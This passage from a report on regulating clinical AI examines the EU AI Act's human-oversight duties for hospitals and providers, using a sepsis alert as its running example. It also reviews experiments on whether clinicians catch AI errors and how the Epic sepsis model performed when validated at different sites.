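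The instructions for the second Epic model would presumably have to explain that early scores are unreliable without a complete blood count. A hospital could then check how quickly its laboratory returns this test before buying the software. But each hospital still has to calculate the positive predictive value from its own data.

The FDA recommends much of this for decision-support software, but EU law requires disclosure, which does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

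### What the hospital has to do

Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. Under Article 26(2), they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, also lists input data quality among the deployer's oversight tasks. This matters for a sepsis alert, which runs on the hospital's own patient records.

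Competence and training are different, and the hospital needs someone on duty who has both. An experienced nurse may be very good at recognising sepsis but not know that this score is unreliable in the first hour, while a new employee may have completed the software course without ever having seen a patient in septic shock.

Authority is easier to overlook. A nurse may be free to ignore a false alarm but need a doctor to order the blood test or antibiotics that a true alert calls for. If hospital policy requires a full set of tests after every alert, the nurse has no authority to disregard one, even if they can dismiss the message on the screen.

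The Act does not define "necessary support" or set a minimum number of staff. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's measures. That is understandable in a law that covers employers and banks as well as hospitals, but a hospital could assign a well-trained nurse who has no time to oversee the system. An inspector could argue that this nurse lacks the necessary support.

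The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened the more general training duty in Article 4. That article had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any individual's level of it. Article 26(2) remains stricter, so a hospital that assigns an untrained nurse to oversee a high-risk alert system cannot defend itself by showing that it offered everyone a course.

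### Where the provider cannot specify enough

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before it puts the system on the market. The provider may not know enough to do this well for a hospital ward it has never seen.

Suppose the instructions for a sepsis alert require a trained clinician to complete an assessment within 15 minutes, and each assessment takes 10 minutes. One nurse can manage this if the alerts come one at a time. If two arrive together, the nurse finishes the second assessment after 20 minutes, and the hospital has not followed the instructions.

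How often this happens depends on the alert rate. If alerts arrive at random and one nurse with no other duties handles them in order, the nurse misses the limit for about 9% of alerts at an average of one an hour. At an average of three an hour, the nurse misses it for about 36%, even though assessments take up only half the nurse's time. The alert rate depends on the patients, the threshold and the size of the ward, none of which the provider knows when it writes the instructions.

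The provider can partly solve this by stating conditions instead of a fixed procedure. It could set a maximum number of alerts per nurse, require a laboratory that returns blood counts within an hour, or supply a method for calculating the alert rate from the hospital's past records. A hospital that could not meet the conditions would then know not to use the software, or to change the threshold or staffing first. The Act separately requires training and test data to take account of the intended setting, but the provider cannot learn from this who will be on duty.

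Providers may use instructions to pass responsibility to hospitals. A sentence such as "a qualified clinician must promptly verify every alert" places no burden on the provider, but Article 26(1) obliges the hospital to follow it. An assessor could object that the measure does not fit the context of use, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) requires the provider and the hospital to agree that a measure is workable before the software goes live. The purchase contract is the sensible place for that agreement.

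### When a hospital changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A tool that predicts how long patients will stay so that managers can plan beds is probably not high-risk. If a hospital starts using the predictions to decide which emergency patients to see first, it becomes the tool's provider, because Annex III lists that use as high-risk. The hospital must then produce the technical documentation, assess the system against the Act and design the oversight measures itself. The original provider must cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

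The sepsis alert is a harder case because it is probably already high-risk. Emergency doctors might start treating a low score as a reason to send patients home. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment, and that affects either compliance or the purpose assessed. If the hospital reprogrammed the alert to suggest discharge, that change would seem to meet the definition. If the doctors only read the existing score differently, the software is the same, and it is much less clear that Article 25 applies. The hospital would still breach Article 26(1) if the instructions do not allow that use.

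A European hospital that adjusts a sepsis model on its own data, as the health systems studied by Wong and colleagues did, should not become a provider if the original provider planned for the adjustment. Providers that want hospitals to adapt their software therefore have a good reason to describe the permitted changes in advance.

### When the duties start

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The December 2027 date applies to software that ranks emergency patients but is not a medical device. The August 2028 date applies to a sepsis alert that is a device and needs independent assessment.

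A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hospital could buy a sepsis alert in 2030 that has none of the measures in Article 14. The Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which may apply to some public hospitals.

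The exemption ends when the provider makes a significant change to the design. It is a reasonable way to avoid recalls, but it could discourage a provider from improving an old model.

### Whether medical devices stay under Article 14

Article 14 will apply to medical devices from August 2028 unless the law changes again. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections, and medical devices are in Section A. The high-risk requirements apply directly to Section A products, alongside the product law itself. Very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products, and legislators are supposed to write similar requirements into the laws for those products over time.

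According to MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, the European Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into product laws during the 2026 Omnibus negotiations. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep the duties under the AI Act as well as those under the product laws. The Council's position prevailed, and only machinery moved to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

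The Omnibus could still narrow Article 14 for devices. It requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equivalent or better protection and the corresponding AI Act duties can be limited. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the rules on oversight and instructions. It does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent people to oversee the system.

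The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could bring a larger change by revising device law and moving devices to Section B. The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes that very few provisions of the AI Act would then still apply to them. Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center points out in *AI in Medicine* that the Commission could add requirements through later acts.

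Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection bodies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. This suggests that the committee did not remove the AI exemption. The association's members are paid to carry out such checks, but its point about them is relevant because the product route into the high-risk class depends on them, so fewer checks would also mean fewer devices classed as high-risk. Parliament as a whole and the Council still have to agree on the revision before it can become law.

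MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that moving devices to Section B would apply the same safeguards more coherently, and that devices would still have to meet all the relevant requirements, including human oversight. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposes a similar amendment to the Omnibus, argues that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations.

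The campaigners are closer to the truth about the immediate legal effect. Article 14 does not apply directly to Section B products, so human oversight would remain a legal requirement for them only if it were added to device law. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science quoted by Medical Device Network, thought it uncertain how, when or even whether all the requirements would be added, and considered those on human oversight essential.

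Existing device law would fill part of the gap. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and to consider users' training and work environment, but it does not set out the five abilities in Article 14.

When legislators moved machinery to Section B, they limited the loss of protection by requiring the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements include Article 14, which requires systems to be designed for oversight, but not Article 26, which requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it. If medical devices were moved on the same terms, the maker would still have to design an alert that a trained nurse could override, but the AI Act would no longer require the hospital to provide the trained nurse.

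### How the two sets of rules fit together

While both regimes apply, manufacturers have to combine them. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national device authorities, and the EU's AI Board published the main guidance, MDCG 2025-6, in June 2025. It treats the AI Act and device law as complementary. The device manufacturer will usually be the provider under the AI Act. The device's risk class helps decide whether the system is high-risk, because it determines whether the device needs independent assessment. High-risk status under the AI Act does not push a device into a higher class under device law.

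A maker can keep one set of technical documents and one quality management system for both laws. The maker of the sepsis alert, for example, could use one risk file to record both software faults and the risk that nurses over-rely on the score, along with the design feature or training meant to reduce that over-reliance. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the maker still has to meet whichever requirement is stricter.

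MDCG 2025-6 predates the Omnibus, so the start dates it uses are outdated. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish, by 1 August 2027, further guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law.

### The draft standard and Spain's advice

Providers were expecting more detail from a European standard, EN 18229-1, which was originally going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, now lists EN 18229-1 as a draft on logging alone. Human oversight has moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, on which DIN held a public enquiry from 7 August to 7 October 2026.

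The new draft covers several matters that Article 14 leaves vague. Its table of contents, which DIN has published, lists clauses on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias and situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Other clauses cover when a provider may leave a measure to the deployer and limits on the remaining risk, the two matters on which the sepsis alert's provider most needs guidance. For biometric identification, the draft covers the independence of reviewers and technical ways to block matches that nobody has reviewed.

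The final version of the standard could come fairly quickly. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the European standards bodies agreed to allow publication without a second formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive. Following the standard will create a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal.

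Spain's AI regulator has published a non-binding guide based on a Spanish pilot scheme with companies (AESIA, 2025). It recommends that the provider supply an interface suited to each type of user, and governance guidance that the deployer adapts to its own organisation. It also recommends that the deployer run acceptance tests before use, train everyone who works with the system and assess what they have learned. In one of the guide's examples, a faulty sensor causes an insulin pump to propose the wrong dose. The doctor supervising the pump needs the information in medical terms, while the technician needs it in technical terms.

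This division of work suits the hospital better than fixed instructions would, because it assumes that someone will adapt the oversight to the place. The guide is less convincing when it describes final responsibility as inherent to the people who interact with the system. Article 14 does not make the nurse answerable for a defective alert, and the Act requires the provider and the hospital to equip and support the nurse.

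AESIA's most concrete suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether users trust it too much. A hospital would be wise to use this mode only in training, since with live patients a false alert would take a nurse away from someone else and a suppressed alert could hide a real case. Article 14 sets no pass mark, so the hospital would have to decide how many planted errors its nurses can miss before it stops relying on their review.

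## Do human reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of the software's mistakes and miss many others. In the experiments described here, clinicians resisted wrong advice from about a fifth to more than four fifths of the time. The rate depended on their experience, how obvious the error was and how the software presented its advice.

Most of the experiments that compared clinicians with and without AI also found that they did better with it. A hospital could get this benefit even if its staff accepted nearly every error the software made. Oversight rules, however, assume that reviewers will notice when the software is wrong.

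### What happens when the advice is wrong

The most direct test is to give clinicians wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

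Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases on which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in top diagnoses on the other three was about twice the average, or around 37 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

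The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and had learned to look for errors, so the result casts some doubt on FDA's assumption that a clinician with enough time will not rely primarily on the software. It also casts doubt on the expectation behind the AI Act that awareness of automation bias will help. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review, reports that incorrect AI recommendations in that study made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

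Intensive-care doctors in London did much better in a case similar to the sepsis alert. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, then saw a dose that supposedly came from an AI system. In two of the six cases, the dose was dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion count as catches. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

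This was an observational study, and several features made the errors easier to catch. The errors were extreme overdoses or underdoses, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors chose their own dose before seeing the recommendation. They also knew that the supposed system had been tested only on past records. The 83% is therefore probably near the upper end of what a hospital could expect.

Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not go back to the chart or the monitor to investigate. This suggests they recognised bad doses from experience. Experience is less likely to help a nurse spot a sepsis score that is wrong but plausible, because nurses have no similar sense of what the score should be.

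### When errors are rare

The researchers in Pakistan planted errors in half the recommendations, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which the software's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120 (10%), adopting the error made the pathologist less accurate. The pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, because the 12 exclude cases where the pathologist would have made the same mistake without the software.

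Rare errors do less damage in total, but each one may be harder to notice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) points out that high accuracy can make users more likely to accept an error unnoticed. A doctor who has seen 200 good recommendations has less reason to check the next one than a doctor who has just seen two bad ones. None of the trials here varied the error rate while holding everything else constant, so the size of this effect is unclear.

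The sepsis alert has both problems. On the 2% ward described earlier, most alerts are false, so nurses get used to dismissing them and may dismiss a real one. Missed cases are rare, and the software doesn't prompt nurses to look for them.

### What review does to 1,000 cases

A reviewer can also change a correct output to a wrong one, so whether review helps depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many they introduce.

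Suppose a hospital's software errs in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects half of those errors, which leaves 50, but also wrongly overrides 3% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 27. The total falls from 100 errors to 77. If time pressure cuts the correction rate to 20%, 80 of the original errors remain and the same 27 are added, for a total of 107, which is more than the software would have made alone.

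To break even, this reviewer has to correct at least 27 of the 100 errors. The threshold rises quickly as the software improves:

| Software errors per 1,000 cases | Left if the reviewer corrects 50% | Left if the reviewer corrects 20% | Correction rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 124 | 184 | 12% |
| 100 | 77 | 107 | 27% |
| 50 | 54 | 69 | 57% |
| 20 | 39 | 45 | Not achievable |

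In the last row, a reviewer who overrides 3% of the 980 correct outputs introduces about 29 errors. That is more than the software made, so the final error count would rise even if the reviewer caught every mistake the software made. As software improves, reviewers therefore have to become more careful about when they override it, as well as better at finding its mistakes.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some are worse than others. Suppose the software's 100 errors are missed cases of sepsis and the reviewer's 27 are unnecessary blood tests. The hurried reviewer has then found 20 patients with sepsis and added 27 unnecessary tests, which most hospitals would accept. If the reviewer's errors are instead dismissed alerts for patients who had sepsis, the review does harm.

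The London doctors stopped 29% of safe recommendations. Several doses are usually acceptable, so a doctor who rejects one safe dose and gives another has not made an error.

### Reviewers compared with the software alone

A study of dermatologists allows the same calculation on real decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answers and cited sources of CORA, a language-model system. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

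The paper's counts imply that CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). In the table's terms, the physicians corrected only 31 of its 92 errors (34%) and wrongly departed from 67 of its 644 correct answers (about 10%). They made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA's help, while CORA alone would have made 92.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in decision tasks. Combinations tended to outperform both the people and the AI when the people were the more accurate of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

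Trials with doctors since then have been somewhat more favourable. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from giving doctors access to GPT-4, although the model did well on its own. A follow-up, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), used the same cases with a customised version of the model that compared its reasoning with the doctor's. It randomised 70 US clinicians to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Those who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different.

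Wu and colleagues tested 101 US generalist physicians on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, with varying access to AI. Access to AI improved the plans, but they still scored below those the leading models wrote alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations from the model. But they also added useful steps that the model had missed, and the researchers calculate that a combined plan would have scored higher than either. Physicians who used the chatbot averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case, so they did little to test its advice.

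Human review poses a problem for regulators because a reviewer can make a good system slightly worse. But this happens only when the software is more accurate than its users at the task, which can't be assumed for a sepsis alert whose warnings are mostly false.

### Experience, time and workload

Experience helps reviewers catch the software's mistakes, but they still miss some. The clearest older evidence is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

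Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Readers with moderate experience got 81.3% right with correct suggestions and 24.8% with wrong ones. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because all three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, a hospital that measured performance only on ordinary cases would not have seen how much the groups differed when the suggestions were wrong.

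Specialist skill did not eliminate automation bias in a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues either. Forty clinicians looked for a torn ligament on knee MRI scans in a randomised crossover design. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the study's finding that 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance were attributable to automation bias. This figure is a share of their errors and does not measure how often they followed bad advice.

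Less experienced staff can partly make up for their inexperience by asking for help. In the London simulation, junior doctors sought a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. They stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations, about the same as the seniors' 91%. A junior nurse on a night shift might do as well as a senior one if a colleague is available to advise them.

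The evidence on time pressure is less clear than FDA's guidance suggests. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong AI estimate about 7% of the time, and the time limit did not raise this rate. But it did make them rely more on the AI, so their errors were larger when they were misled.

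Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found that people relied more on automation when rushed, while at least one found that they relied on it less. It would therefore be wrong to treat the fall from 50% to 20% in the example above as a measured effect.

Workload is harder to study than a time limit because it includes interruptions and competing tasks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a design workshop in which people with relevant expertise had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake they thought the AI was likely to make. The workshop didn't test accuracy, but it gives some idea of how people handle a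 heavy workload. Nurses with too many alerts presumably make similar choices, whether or not the hospital has a policy on it.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, including bad advice. That matters because US law exempts some software on the basis that clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations.

In a 2023 randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from systematically biased AI models, with or without visual explanations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and the explanations did not eliminate the effect. Text explanations have not clearly done better. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers, though the estimates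 were very imprecise.

The best recent evidence in favour of explanations is a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the others got GPT-4's advice as a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in the advice were GPT-4's own. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the other two formats' improvements were not statistically significant.

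The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's mistakes, but its figures on wrong diagnoses support this only weakly. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when they saw a plain diagnosis. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with it and 75% without it. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in a stricter analysis limited to cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. That analysis also excluded many of the cases in which the advice could have made a difference.

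Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, agreeing with a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. In this experiment, the list seems to have made its top item more convincing, although one might expect several options, which FDA's third criterion favours, to make a doctor think harder. The study was not designed to find out why, but the four weaker alternatives may have made the first look good by comparison.

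Citations can be just as persuasive. When CORA was wrong and physicians had initially been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the quality of the citations, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. Still, the physicians read the evidence and judged whether it supported CORA's answer, as an attentive reviewer should, and in 15 cases this led them to give up a correct answer.

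An explanation is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check independently. If a sepsis alert lists a rising heart rate and low blood pressure, the nurse can measure both again, whereas a fluent paragraph about why the patient probably has sepsis mostly gives the nurse a reason to agree.

### Reading order, warnings and training

Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who decided before seeing the AI's opinion and those who saw it first. Deciding first is commonly suggested as a way to keep the software from anchoring clinicians' judgement, but those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. The trial did not plant errors and the AI was usually right, so the results show which order helps clinicians make better use of good advice, but not which helps them reject bad advice.

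The trial also found anchoring in the other direction, with the AI influenced by the clinician. When clinicians went first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Output that repeats the clinician's answers has little value as a second opinion. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar weakness because it relied on antibiotic orders.

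There is stronger evidence that warnings help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without reliability cues. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The cues included the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

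This result is promising because physicians can read a traffic light in a second. But its value depends on whether the other models detect the error, and they may detect a planted mistake more easily than one that language models tend to share. Physicians could also come to trust a green light as uncritically as they trusted the original advice.

The case for training is weaker than its prominence in the rules suggests. All the participants in both planted-error trials had received AI training, so neither trial measured its effect, but both show that a large problem remained despite it. Practicing with wrong outputs and getting feedback on which ones were missed might work better than a general course, but neither trial tested this.

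### Loss of skill

Reviewers need the skill to do the task themselves, and using the software may erode it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors there performed without the software, some before its introduction and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

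If skill loss caused the whole difference, doctors working without the software would now find adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients than before. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. It also covers a visual skill that doctors practise many times a day. The skill of recognising sepsis, which draws on several kinds of information, may not fade in the same way.

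Even a smaller loss of skill would matter if a hospital had to switch off a faulty sepsis alert, because its nurses may have done little manual screening for years. The loss would be hard to see while the software was running, because the team's results could stay the same or improve. A hospital could check for it by having staff assess some patients before seeing the score and tracking how often they are right.

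### What a written case cannot show

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases or single images, and a ward differs in ways that could make reviewers better or worse at catching mistakes. A written case gives the doctor the relevant facts, whereas on a ward someone has to notice that the patient is confused, order the test and follow up the result. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their study assumed these skills rather than assessing them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* states that most randomised evidence on language models has this limitation, and describes a trial that used live, simulated consultations instead.

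Ward staff also get second chances. A nurse who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert may see the patient again an hour later, and a colleague may notice what the nurse missed. A doctor in a vignette study submits only one answer, so the laboratory results would tend to understate how well reviewers perform on wards.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Volunteers know that researchers are watching, have no other patients and finish within an hour or so, too soon for alert fatigue, which takes weeks to develop. Most participants were also doctors working on a diagnosis, whereas a sepsis alert often goes to a nurse who must decide whether to interrupt a doctor.

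Planted errors mostly test whether people follow bad advice, and test much less whether people notice that the software has failed to warn them. Overlooking such omissions may be the more serious problem. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems working alone, omissions made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors.

The experiments are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it will. A hospital should not base a staffing plan on the 34% correction rate from the dermatology study.

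### Green's objection and the reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued from earlier evidence that people are largely unable to do what such policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend, because it can point to the official who reviews the output. When the tool causes harm, that official takes the blame, even though the agency and the vendor made the decisions that mattered. Green would instead require agencies to justify their oversight with evidence.

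The experiments support the two parts of his argument to different degrees. The claim that people oversee algorithms badly holds up fairly well on average, but the London doctors show that experienced people with time and a senior colleague available can stop most dangerous advice, at least when the danger is obvious. The claim about legitimacy concerns institutions, so no vignette study can test it. It could easily apply to a hospital, where a manager worried about a sepsis alert's false alarms may feel reassured that "a nurse checks every one" without asking how many the nurse gets right.

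Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from bad design. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity to reduce risk, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Placing a person next to the software would not be enough to meet this definition. The paper also divides oversight into several layers. A radiologist can correct one report, a developer can watch for drift across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer can require the developer to retrain the model.

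Layered oversight addresses a weakness in the way people usually picture oversight. A nurse who sees ten alerts in a shift cannot tell whether the share of false ones has risen from 80% to 90%, but someone with a month of records can. The additional layers do not help a patient whose alert the nurse dismisses during that shift.

According to Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues summarise, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to dismiss an alert lacks the power to intervene. One who does not know that the score is unreliable before the blood count arrives lacks the necessary knowledge. Exhaustion at the end of a double shift undermines a nurse's control over their own actions, and a long run of false alarms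 wears down their motivation.

Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that oversight can fail easily, that it may sometimes be impossible, and that a poor design can leave people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They disagree mainly about what a rule should presume. Green would treat human oversight as unproven until an agency shows that it works, while the framework sets out how organisations should build it and then assess it.

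Green's position on this point is stronger for now. The conditions are sensible, but neither framework includes a trial showing that wards that meet them catch more errors than wards that don't. The closest evidence is the traffic-light experiment, which tested one pair of cues in six written cases. A hospital can at least measure how many of the software's errors its own staff correct and how many correct outputs they override. Article 14 of the AI Act requires neither measurement, so a hospital could comply without knowing how many errors its reviewers leave uncorrected.

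## How is software tested for the setting where it will be used?

A careful hospital tests software in stages, first on past records, then on live cases with the outputs hidden, then with its own staff in simulations, and finally on a few wards. Neither EU nor US law requires a hospital to do all of this, and many hospitals do much less.

Researchers distinguish three kinds of test by where the patient data come from. Internal validation uses data from the same source as the model's training data, such as records the developer held back. External validation uses data from another source. Local validation uses data from the site that will use the model. A study at the University of Michigan's hospital is therefore an external validation for Epic and a local one for that hospital, but it gives a hospital in Ohio only limited evidence of how the model would perform there.

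*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of pre-launch tests, describes how much a model's performance can change between sites. A model that predicted severe bleeding after childbirth performed well in development, but its AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance, fell to 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to local data raised the AUC to 0.75.

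### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an external validation covering 38,455 hospitalisations, which found an AUC of 0.63. Bellibatlu and colleagues recount that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while producing alerts for 18% of hospitalisations. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that about 12% of the alerts were correct. These figures imply that roughly 6,900 hospitalisations had an alert, of which about 830 involved sepsis, and that roughly 1,700 other sepsis cases had no alert.

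Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the model across nine hospitals in one network and looked for reasons its performance varied. Wong and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that complex patients and higher sepsis rates affect how well such models work.

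Some of the variation came from the researchers' methods. The 0.83 came from a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. In a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only the scores from before treatment began. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from patients whose doctors were already treating them for sepsis.

### The revised model at four health systems

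The second version, released in 2022, lets each customer fit the model to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The revised model was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its results still varied a good deal:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
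| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity when sensitivity is 60% | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
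| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

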